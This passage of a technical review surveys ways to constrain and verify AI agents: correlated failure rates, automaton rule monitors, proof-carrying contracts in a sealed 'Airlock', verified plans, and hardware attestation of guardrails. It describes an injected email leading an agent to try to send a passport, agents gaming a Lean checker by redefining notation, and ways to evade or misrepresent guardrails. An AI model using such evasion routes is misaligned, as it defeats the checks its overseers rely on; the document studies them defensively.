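Businesses often chain several agents, or have one check another. Bhardwaj's first paper calculates their combined reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of the agents and the handoffs between them. If five agents each keep their contract 95% of the time, and four handoffs each work 98% of the time, the combined reliability is $0.95^5 \times 0.98^4$, or about 71%. This assumes that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

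The sequel tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and finance jobs, called missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to a second, and fixed code, not a language model, decided whether each had kept its contract. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters. The second ran a different model in each group of 6,000 missions:

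| Second agent's model | First failed | Second failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small (same model)** | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| **Ministral 8B (same company)** | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| **Gemma 3 12B (different company)** | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. They failed together more often than that, and part of the excess could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But in another arrangement, where the agents never saw each other's output, two copies still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed.

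Ministral fails more often than the other model, which by itself reduces the overlap, so its lower figure doesn't mean that buying both models from one company is safer. After adjusting for failure rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model clearly weakened the link, but that changing the company as well made no consistent difference. They tried only one substitute of each kind.

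Suppose the agency has a second copy of its refund agent check the first, each fails 10% of the time, and they overlap as much as the Mistral copies did. If both fail with probability $x$, at least one fails with probability $0.2 - x$, so

$$\frac{x}{0.2 - x} = 0.9, \qquad x \approx 0.095.$$

Both copies fail together about 9.5% of the time, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give 1%. The second copy catches about one in nineteen of the first copy's failures.

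The overlap may be smaller for agents that rarely fail. When the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first, it failed on 1.7% of missions, the second agent failed on 5.9%, and the overlap was 29%. With that overlap, two agents that each fail on 10% of missions would both fail on about 4.5%. The main experiment used mid-sized models, and how often the strongest models fail on the same missions is still untested.

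Shared failures help a chain in which every agent must succeed, because fewer missions are spoiled when the agents fail on the same ones. The two Mistral copies both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, while multiplying their success rates gives only 38.1%. Multiplying therefore underestimates the reliability of such a chain, although it overestimates that of a backup.

### A guarantee without independence

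Someone who knows only how reliable each agent is, and assumes nothing about how their failures overlap, can still calculate a guaranteed minimum. For $m$ agents with reliabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_m$, the chance that all succeed is at least

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\Big).$$

For four agents, each with a reliability of 0.75, this is $3 - 3 = 0$. The team never succeeds if each agent fails on a different quarter of the missions, and it succeeds 75% of the time if they all fail on the same quarter. Multiplying the four reliabilities gives 32%, but the reliabilities alone give no reason to prefer that figure to any other between 0 and 75%.

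Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the possible range for how often all of them succeed. If three agents each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, all three must succeed together between 33.0% and 46.5% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this idea to certify a minimum rate of complete success. For four agents, there are 16 patterns of success and failure. Their method finds the probabilities of those patterns that make complete success as rare as possible while still agreeing with the measurements, with an allowance for sampling error.

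For four copies of Mistral Small tested on 717 missions, the certificate uses measurements of single agents and pairs to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that all four succeed at least 24.55% of the time. Adding measurements of groups of three raises that lower bound to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions, and a standard lower confidence limit calculated from that result would be about 50%. The certificate is therefore most useful when nobody has run the whole team together.

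A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of how failures overlap, but its estimates can be badly wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose single and paired success rates fitted such a model perfectly but whose three-way success rate did not. With 250 missions, the model's lower bound was correctly below the true three-way rate in only 36% of the simulations. With 2,000 missions, this fell to 1% because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

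The certificate holds for one mix of missions, one arrangement of agents and one set of model versions. An update to the model voids it, and nobody has measured how quickly it becomes unreliable as the missions change.

Three self-described independent researchers wrote the sequel. They fixed their main hypotheses before collecting data, reported the one that failed and released their code, which makes the 90.0% easier to trust than the first paper's results. But they also wrote both the contracts and the scoring code, and they repeat the first paper's single-agent results without rerunning those experiments. Other researchers have mostly compared the framework's design with their own. For example, *The Accountability Horizon*, a 2026 paper on groups of people and agents, accepts such contracts as assurance for single agents but argues that they are not enough in some groups.

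### Rules about the order of actions

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a system that handles rules about the order of actions, such as one that allows a refund only after a manager approves it. Two of the three authors list the company Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and two list the University of California, Berkeley.

ContrAgent treats an agent's session as a sequence of tool calls, which are the agent's requests to act on other systems. Its rules combine simple tests, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 500", with the words "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". The software converts each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The machine for the approval rule starts in the state "not approved" and rejects refunds until an approval moves it to "approved". Counters cover the whole session, so a rule can also detect an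 agent that gets around a 500-euro limit by paying 100 euros ten times.

While a session runs, a contract is either failed, idle, or active. It is failed if the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, idle if the assumption has permanently stopped holding, and active otherwise. If the policy service goes down permanently, ContrAgent blocks the action but doesn't count it as the agent's violation. If a customer goes unanswered, the contract stays active until the session ends, then fails.

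The same automaton can check actions live or grade a recording afterward. It always produces the same result for the same sequence, whereas a language model acting as judge may not. But ContrAgent does not cover rules such as "be polite", which no fixed test captures well. Xiao and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks and describe its results as competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails. Its live checks took a tiny fraction of the time per call.

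### Contracts for keeping an agent in order

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), independent researcher Yang Song focuses more on what happens after launch. Song argues that most changes in an agent's behavior start outside the team that runs it, for example when a supplier retires a model or someone revises a policy. The contract is a written specification with numbered rules, and the team retests the agent against them after every change.

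One rule in Song's contracts would help the refund agent when the payment database times out. A timeout gives the agent no evidence about whether the customer paid, which is different from evidence that the customer didn't. The rule requires the agent to say what is missing, then either withhold a decision or pass the case to a person. Permissions are enforced outside the model, so a persuasive email can't change them.

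Song also objects to judging a new version by its average score, because a release could raise accuracy from 86% to 91% and still leak personal data more often. The team therefore repeats each test situation several times and counts it as passed only if every attempt succeeds, including in tests of safety rules. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time passes ten attempts in a row only about 60% of the time.

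Song offers a small executable test suite and an invented example about approving product reviews, but no benchmark or controlled experiment, and states that Bhardwaj's evidence is stronger. Song's method is best read as advice on writing and maintaining contracts.

### Whose rules, and whose monitor

These systems mostly serve companies that want to control their own agents. The family and the agency have different interests, so they also have to agree on whose rules apply and who runs the monitor.

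*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) covers one simple kind of shared rule, a budget. Its contracts cap an agent's computing, time and costs, and an agent that delegates work can't pass on more of the budget than it received. A budget limits how much an agent uses, but not what the agent does with those resources.

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) point out that an agent can have permission to issue a refund and still go against its owner's wishes by issuing it, for instance because the owner wanted a manager to look at it first. Their system, AgentBound, checks each action against the agent's permissions, rules signed by its owner, and the website's description of what the action does, and applies the strictest verdict. It then issues a signed receipt that identifies the exact versions of the rules it used, so that an outsider can repeat the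 decision later.

Such receipts would let the family check that the monitor applied the agreed rules to each recorded action. They are reliable only if the signing keys are safe and every action passes through the monitor. If the agency runs the monitor and also has a second route to the payment system, payments made by that route leave no receipt.

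## Proof-carrying contracts: a proof for every action

A monitor has to work out, at the moment of each action, whether the action breaks a rule. Whoever wants to act can do that work instead. The supplier of a program, or an agent that wants to make a payment, attaches a mathematical proof that the rules will hold, and the other side only has to check the proof.

### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. An application that wanted only some of the data packets arriving from the network could save time by giving the operating system a packet filter, a small program that picks out those packets. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter there could damage everything else on the machine.

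Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, found a way for the kernel to accept filters from anyone. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the logic behind it. The method has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. For a packet filter, the policy might allow access only to the packet and a small scratch area of memory.
2. The supplier computes a verification condition from the program's instructions. This is a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. For example, an instruction that reads memory at address $r+8$ adds the requirement that the program may read $r+8$.
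3. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
4. The receiver computes the formula again and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

The receiver doesn't have to know or trust the program's author. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes and the old proof usually no longer proves it. If it still does, the altered program is safe too.

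Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language, which has no protection against memory errors. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the usual system, which interpreted each instruction and checked every memory access. Necula's second example was a short assembly function that adds up a list of numbers for a program in a higher-level language, with a proof that the function would conform to the way that language stores its data.

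These proofs covered memory safety and data types but not whether a filter picks the right packets, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

Finding a proof took Necula and Lee about 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times as long as checking it, provided their software didn't get stuck. When it did, a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. The filters also contained no loops. To prove something about a loop, the supplier has to find a statement that stays true each time around, which Necula calls the main difficulty in the general case. The checker doesn't have to find these facts or statements, and a simple version takes a couple of pages of code.

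Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Language models have since become good at writing formal proofs, and we can use their proofs without trusting the models. Freer and Subramanian (2026) make this point in *Lecture 14*, a set of MIT lecture notes, about Lean, the proof language that Duclaux and colleagues used. A small core program checks every Lean proof, so a proof that passes is as good as any other, even if its author is unreliable.

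### Proving the action instead of the agent

Proof-carrying code requires a proof about the whole program before it runs. The travel agency can't supply one for an agent built on a large language model, and a FairBot would defect against that agent for the same reason.

Ciliberto and colleagues instead ask for a proof about each action. Suppose the agency's agent has committed 1,400 of the family's 2,000 euros and wants to book a room for 500. The total will be 1,900 euros whether the agent is honest, careless or following instructions from a malicious email, so a proof that the booking stays within the budget needs no facts about the agent's weights, instructions or motives. However, the agent needs a new proof for every action, and the family learns nothing about what the agent will try next.

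The agent doesn't have to reason in formal logic itself, since it can pass the proof to another program or to a model that specializes in proofs.

### The travel contract

The family and the agency sign a contract written in a formal language. In ordinary words, it contains:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Clauses that must hold at every moment** | The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees; the passport goes only to the consulate; every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
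| **Goal** | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| **In safekeeping** | The passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros, which is separate from the travel budget |
| **Expert** | A language model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| **Ending** | The agency gets the 300 euros when the goal is met; the family gets them back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

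The Airlock, the sealed environment in which the agency's agent runs, acts as a third party and holds the 300 euros in escrow until the work is done. The agent can act on the outside world only through the contract's five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download email, send the passport and claim the fee.

Each tool comes with a model that describes every result a call might have. In the model for a booking of up to $q$ euros, the record of commitments either stays the same or grows by $q$. The Airlock uses the clauses, the model and what the agent can currently see to work out what the agent has to prove.

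Let $C(s)$ mean that all the clauses hold in state $s$, and let $D(s,s')$ mean that, according to the model, the requested call can lead from $s$ to $s'$. For every state $s$ that satisfies the clauses and matches what the agent sees, the agent must prove

$$\exists s'\; D(s,s') \quad\text{and}\quad \forall s'\,\big(D(s,s') \to C(s')\big).$$

The first part means that the model covers this call. The second part means that every possible result satisfies the contract, including states the system passes through while the call is still running. Without the first part, an agent could request a call for which the model lists no results, and the second part would be true only because there were no results to check.

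If the agent can see that it has already committed $b$ euros, the budget part of this statement reduces to

$$b + q \le 2{,}000.$$

### One booking accepted, two requests refused

The agent asks the expert about Hotel Aurora, and the expert rates it 8. The agent then requests the first night for up to 900 euros. No money is committed yet, so it has to prove that $0 + 900 \le 2{,}000$ and that 8 is at least 7. Lean's automation can prove both in one line, and the Airlock makes the booking.

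Suppose the second night costs 500 euros and the agent then finds a room for 650. It has to prove that $1{,}400 + 650 \le 2{,}000$. This is false, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock returns an error without contacting the hotel. The agent can still book a suitable room for up to 600.

Next, the agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent believes the email and tries to send it, but it would first have to prove that this address belongs to the approved consulate, which it can't. The Airlock doesn't need to recognize the email as a trick. The agent can't send the passport another way either, because it never sees the passport's contents, and every tool that can send them records the recipient.

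The same check applies when the agency would profit from a booking. The agent wants to book the Belvedere, a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating yet. The expert then gives it a 5, which is too low. The agent can't get a different rating by asking again, because the Airlock stores the first answer and reuses it. If the expert had given the Belvedere a 7, the booking would have gone through despite the commission, because the contract has no clause about commissions.

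To claim its fee, the agent has to prove that the goal has been met. It first tries while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock rejects the request. Once the consulate grants the visa, the same request succeeds and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. Because the agency can't collect before the work is finished and the family can't withhold payment afterward, neither has to predict what the other will do about payment.

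### Why a hostile agent can't break the clauses

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold:

- every clause holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes;
- the Airlock starts paying the fee only if the goal has been met;
- if the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

The Airlock starts the contract only in a state where the clauses hold. Each call it then carries out comes with a proof that the clauses will still hold during and after the call. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, and the parties have a proof from the outset that this routine also preserves the clauses. The clauses therefore hold for as long as the contract runs.

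The agent's only role in this argument is to submit requests and attempted proofs, and the argument holds whatever they are. The agency can therefore replace its model without anyone redoing the proof.

The control routine is necessary because the agent can break a clause by doing nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud on a fixed budget. Say the budget is 2,000 euros, the bill is already 1,800, the jobs cost up to 10 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 15 minutes. If the routine stops them now, the bill will reach at most 1,950 euros. If it waits another ten minutes, the bill could reach 2,050, so it has to stop them now, whatever the agent is working on.

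Time also passes while the agent looks for a proof, so the agent must show that its call will remain safe after a number of further control steps that it chooses. A proof that allows for more steps is harder to find, but if the agent allows for too few, its request expires.

The guarantee limits what the agent can do wrong but doesn't make it do anything useful. The agency's agent could book two nights for 1,400 euros and then stop, without breaking any clause of the contract. After 30 days the family would get its 300 euros back, but no clause covers the two hotel rooms. A family choosing between agencies would still want to know how each agency's agent has performed.

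### What has to be trusted

The theorem rests on seven formal assumptions, which come down to five things:

| Trusted part | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker** | It accepts only valid proofs of the right statement | A bug lets a false proof through |
| **Airlock** | It carries out exactly the call that the proof covers | The amount changes after the check |
| **Isolation** | The agent has no other way to act | The agent has its own copy of the payment password |
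| **Tool models** | They cover everything the tools can do, and the records match the world | A hotel charges more than the model allows |
| **Wording** | The clauses and the goal express what the parties want | The agent meets the goal with a useless trip |

A sound proof checker can still approve a proof of the wrong statement. Lean lets users define new notation, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents used this to cheat a system that accepted Lean proofs. An agent could, for example, redefine notation so that the statement it was supposed to prove became "true". To prevent this, the Airlock builds the statement itself instead of accepting one from the agent. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a separate tool for checking Lean submissions, guards against similar tricks, including extra axioms added by the submission's author.

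Bugs in the checker are a smaller worry, because several independent versions exist. Lean (2026) lists checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean, and notes that a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. If the Airlock accepts only proofs that pass several checkers, one sound checker among them is enough to stop a false proof.

Even when the agent is isolated, if its model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, including the emails it downloads. The parties have to decide whether to accept this gap or require the model to run on protected hardware.

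### How a wrong tool model lets harm through

The Airlock can only reason about its records, so the records have to match what happens to the family's money. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a payment tool that records the maximum amount of a charge before asking the payment provider to authorize the charge. A hotel may charge the account before any receipt arrives. If the tool waited for a receipt before it recorded each payment, the agent could send three payments of 900 euros while the records still showed zero.

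For every payment, the tool and the provider together have to ensure that

$$\text{amount charged} \;\le\; \text{limit authorized} \;\le\; \text{amount recorded}.$$

Adding up all the payments shows that the family is charged at most the recorded total, which the Airlock keeps at or below 2,000 euros. This holds even when charges arrive after the contract has closed.

Suppose the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%, and the model leaves this out. The agent commits exactly 2,000 euros with valid proofs, the hotels charge 2,100, and the family is 100 euros over budget. If the tool recorded each limit plus the 5%, the Airlock would refuse the last booking.

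A hotel confirmation raises a similar problem. The Airlock can check that a message came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the hotel cancels and the record still shows "confirmed", the agency can collect its fee for a trip that is missing a night's lodging. The family is protected only if the record has an expiry date, the hotel honors reservations until then, and the Airlock checks the date before it pays.

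Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging each tool with its model and proofs as a reusable module, so that work done once on a payment tool, for example, would serve many contracts. If an assumption remains, the parties could name someone responsible for it and also record what they have done to reduce the risk, or that they have decided to accept it.

### How a poorly written clause lets harm through

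Perfect tool models don't help if the contract has the wrong terms. The travel contract's goal requires a visa and a booked hotel for each of three nights, so the agent could meet it with three hotels in three different countries. Ciliberto and colleagues give their own example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

The researchers suggest that an AI "formalizer" could help the parties before they sign by drafting the clauses, explaining them in ordinary language, and searching for results that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. If the formalizer showed the family the trip through three countries, they could add a clause about the city. The researchers have not yet developed or tested such an assistant.

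A hotel can also manipulate the expert's rating by tailoring its description to the model that rates it. Because the contract fixes the model and the prompt in advance, an agency with access to the same model could test descriptions of its partner hotel until one scored a 7. Storing the first answer doesn't prevent this if the agency runs the tests before the contract starts. The parties could limit the evidence given to the expert, for example to reviews by past guests.

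### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and theorems in Lean, with computer-checked proofs and explicit assumptions. This is strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that a particular payment provider respects its limits.

The researchers report no practical measurements. Nobody knows yet how often an agent would find its proofs in time, what resources the proofs would require, or how well formal contracts would capture what customers want. The session with the Belvedere and the false visa email is an illustration, and its proofs are only schematic. The researchers describe how to run a proper test. It should count completed tasks as well as violations and refusals, because an Airlock that refused every request would commit no violations.

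The theorems also cover only one agent under one contract. If the agency's agent hired a second agent to handle the visa, or if two agents spent from the same account, the proofs would not apply as they stand. Ciliberto and colleagues leave these cases to a second paper.

### Do the simple cases need proofs?

A policy engine is a program that allows or refuses each action according to fixed rules. FORGE, for example, applies logical rules to the history of an agent's actions. Such a system guarantees that the agent follows the rules, but someone still has to show that following them prevents the harm in question.

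Simple rules can also be too strict. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the family's total within 2,000, but it would forbid a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which comes to 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that an agent using their scheme could justify by proof any action that a safe rule based on the same information would allow. The agent could sometimes also justify actions that the rule forbids.

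A better rule, however, could enforce the travel contract without proofs. A short program that keeps a running total, looks up the recipient in a list and compares a rating with 7 would accept and refuse the same bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine can enforce the exact condition if somebody has first worked it out and a program can decide it.

Proofs become valuable when the desired result is easy to state but the right rule is hard to find. For a self-driving car, "no crash" is a short requirement, but it is hard to list every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. A policy engine needs that list or a cautious substitute for it, while an agent that carries proofs only has to prove that its next maneuver is safe. Nobody has measured whether it could do so quickly enough.

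### Soteria: proving the plan

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan for the task, and a program called Dafny verifies the plan before the agent uses any tool. The proof covers more than a single action but not the whole agent.

The plan is a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, cancels it if the booking is less than 24 hours old, and otherwise refuses. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny finds that the plan can reach the cancellation without this check, so the model has to correct the plan, with up to eight retries.

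The agent may still stray from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan to find another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long jobs with files and documents. They compared it with an agent without any guardrail and with three other guardrails, including Bhardwaj's behavioral contracts. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the success rate of the best alternative, then of Soteria:

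| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules in any of the tests, while every alternative broke some. The monitor blocks any call that would break a formal rule, and the researchers counted violations of those same rules, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and the researchers checked them by hand, then corrected some and added others while reviewing the results. The score therefore doesn't show that the rules capture everything in the policies.

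The higher success rates are better evidence that the method is useful. To see which part of the method raised them, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini followed all the rules in 80% of tasks and succeeded in 50%. Adding the monitor raised these figures to 100% and 60%. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose more, from 38% to 62%.

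He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". That fits the airline and retail results, but not all of the Toolathlon results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, though without a guardrail it broke rules in more than half of the tasks it completed.

Soteria also cost more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan after each message from the customer. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria cost 43 cents instead of 97.

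The benchmarks test Soteria as a tool for a company to control its own agent. If the travel agency used it, the agency would run both the planner and the monitor, and the family would have to take the agency's word that it was doing so. Anyone, even the agency, can host an Airlock, because both parties use attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign.

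## Attestation: from a program's hash to its properties

If the agency hosts the Airlock in its own office, the family never sees the machine and depends on remote attestation to confirm which software it runs.

Remote attestation requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer isolated by hardware so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change its contents. Intel SGX protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer defined in software with its own operating system.

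### How a machine shows what it is running

Attestation takes four steps:

1. While loading the software, the hardware computes its measurement, a cryptographic hash. Changing one character of the software gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second program with the same one.
2. The family's agent sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number. Only the hardware should have access to the signing key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.
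4. The family's agent checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects.

The random number prevents the agency from reusing an old report. The software can also include its own data in the report, such as an encryption key, so that the family can encrypt the passport and only the attested software can read it.

The family's agent can compute the reference value itself if the Airlock's source code is public and every build from it produces an identical file. The basic measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so anything that loads later needs a separate log of hashes.

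### What a hash leaves out

Comparing hashes is a compact form of CliqueBot's comparison and has the same weakness, since every update changes the hash, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. Haldar, Chandra and Franz point out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that users may install any subset of the patches. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 combinations, and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes will always be behind. Users may even put off a security patch so that their machines keep passing the check.

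Secret software causes a bigger problem. Suppose the agency tells the family that its agent's measurement begins with 7c9, and the agency's hardware then proves that a program with this measurement is running. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the family learns only that something with this hash is running. The family can't tell what the program does or whether it contains a backdoor. The hash would be just as valid if the agent steered every booking toward hotels that pay a commission.

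### Two proposals from 2004

In 2004, when attestation chips were just starting to appear in personal computers, two groups of researchers proposed attesting to what a program does instead of which program it is.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried about market power as well as updates. A company selling films online could refuse every computer that didn't run a particular operating system, which would shut out Linux users even if their machines protected the films equally well. Revealing a full list of a machine's software also helps attackers. And if a user has locked data to one exact configuration, the next patch makes the data inaccessible.

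In their scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration $S_0$ and signs a property certificate stating that $S_0$ has some property $P$. When somebody asks whether a machine has property $P$, its security chip makes two checks:

- the machine is currently running the configuration named in the certificate;
- the certificate is for the requested property and comes from a party the questioner trusts.

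If both hold, the chip signs a statement that the machine has property $P$, without revealing $S_0$. After the machine is updated to $S_1$, the third party certifies $S_1$, and the questioner gets the same answer as before. Sadeghi and Stüble also describe versions for existing chips. In one, the machine gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a matching certificate and hardware report but reveals nothing else about them.

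A consumer association could certify the agency's agent in this way, so the family would not need to see the code. But the association would have to inspect it, reach the right conclusion, repeat the work for every release, and withdraw its certificate if someone later found a flaw. Sadeghi and Stüble leave open how to evaluate the properties. The certificate also proves only that the third party signed it. Imamura objects that nobody can tell from the certificate whether any inspection took place.

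Haldar and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs on any type of computer. It has little to do with the virtual machines of TDX and SEV-SNP. Because it has full control over the programs it runs, it can analyze their code, watch their messages, or run a test that a remote party sends. Attestation by hash still identifies the Java virtual machine itself, but the program running on it can be any that passes the checks.

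They tried this on a file-sharing network, where computers tend to accept other computers' claims without verifying them. A checking program examined every outgoing message to ensure that a computer announced only its own address and offered only files it had. Without these rules, an attacker can direct a flood of traffic at a victim by giving the victim's address. Exchanging 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds both with and without the checker. Their second prototype tested the speed and numerical precision of volunteers' computers before assigning them work in a search for large prime numbers.

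The researchers had no attestation hardware, so their prototype's chain of certificates began with the operating system, which a dishonest owner could have replaced. In their design, a hash is good enough for a small public checking program that rarely changes, and that program can then certify something private that changes often. The Airlock and several recent systems for AI still use this division.

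### Proving that a safety filter ran

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's requests, answers or tool calls. A company can easily advertise a guardrail without running it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a developer prove the guardrail ran while keeping the agent private.

A public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, starts inside a TEE, and the TEE measures it. Only then does the developer load the private agent into the wrapper, so the agent isn't part of the measurement, and updating it doesn't change the hash. The wrapper handles everything that goes into and out of the agent. For a request $x$ and a response $r$, the signed report contains the wrapper's measurement and the value

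$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r).$$

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the public wrapper, and recomputes $d$ from the request and the response. If everything matches, this response went through this guardrail.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave must hold a complete operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory.

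The researchers then tested the scheme by tampering with it. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so this result confirms that the researchers implemented the scheme correctly.

The guardrail itself did much worse. On a collection of toxic conversations, the safety model Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were really unsafe. The F1 score combines the two figures:

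$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56.$$

A user could therefore have a valid proof for every response even though the guardrail let through 46 out of 100 unsafe examples. A second guardrail, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false claims but also flagged many true ones.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as a "proof of safety", partly because the filter makes mistakes. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also run a private copy and rewrite harmful answers until one passes. An agent giving financial news could mislead its readers this way and still attach a valid proof to every message. The agent also runs in the same protected area as the guardrail, so if the wrapper lets it execute commands there, it may be able to get around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest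 that developers load only text instructions into the wrapper, and no executable code.

The language models also ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard, the filter's model, over the internet. The proof therefore shows which services the wrapper called, but it doesn't rule out that either service substituted a different model.

The family could avoid the accuracy problem by choosing a guardrail that applies an exact rule, such as the limit of 2,000 euros.

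### Learning a property of secret code

A guardrail controls an agent's output. The family may also want to know about the agent's code, for example that it never copies passport data into a log file. Imamura, of the Japanese company Acompany, describes how a verifier could learn this without seeing the code.

The scheme needs two public programs, a builder and an auditor, each running in a TEE:

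1. The agency gives its secret source code to the builder. The builder turns it into a runnable program and issues a signed report that links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the program.
2. The agency gives the same source code to the auditor, which runs a set of automatic checks. Its signed report links the hash of the source code to the results.
3. The agency starts the program, and its hardware attests the measurement in the usual way.
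4. The family's agent checks all three signatures and compares the hashes.

With made-up hashes, the family's agent would see this:

| Report | What it links |
|---|---|
| **Builder** | Source code a41 produces program 7c9 |
| **Auditor** | Source code a41 passed the check for leaked passport data |
| **Agency's machine** | Program 7c9 is running |

The family can conclude from these reports that the running program comes from source code that passed the check. If the agency had a harmless program audited and ran a different one, the hashes wouldn't match. The first two reports also contain a hash of the build settings, so the agency can't have the code audited under one set of options and build it under another. Everyone must be able to inspect the builder and the auditor, because otherwise the family would only be trusting whoever supplied the reference values for them.

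In principle, updates are no longer a problem, because the agency can run each new version through the same two programs and the family's requirement does not change. But the program's measurement stays the same if the agency replaces software that the program loads while running, such as a shared library, so the family needs separate evidence about that software.

The audit determines what the family learns. A proof checker can establish that a property always holds under stated assumptions, while a fuzzer, which runs a program on random inputs, can show only that nothing went wrong while it ran. The auditor could also check a proof that the agency keeps secret. This would remove one obstacle to the proof-based methods, since both the code's recipient in Necula and Lee's scheme and a FairBot need the other side's program. It wouldn't help with large language models, because no such proof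 exists for them yet.

#### Showing only the good results

The agency can order many audits and send the family only the favorable certificates, all of them genuine. Imamura therefore takes a certificate to mean only that a particular audit, under a particular configuration, produced the listed results, which is much weaker than a claim that no audit ever failed.

The effect can be large when an audit involves chance. Suppose a program with a serious flaw has a 10% chance of getting through one round of random testing without trouble. A developer who repeats the round 22 times has a

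$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%$$

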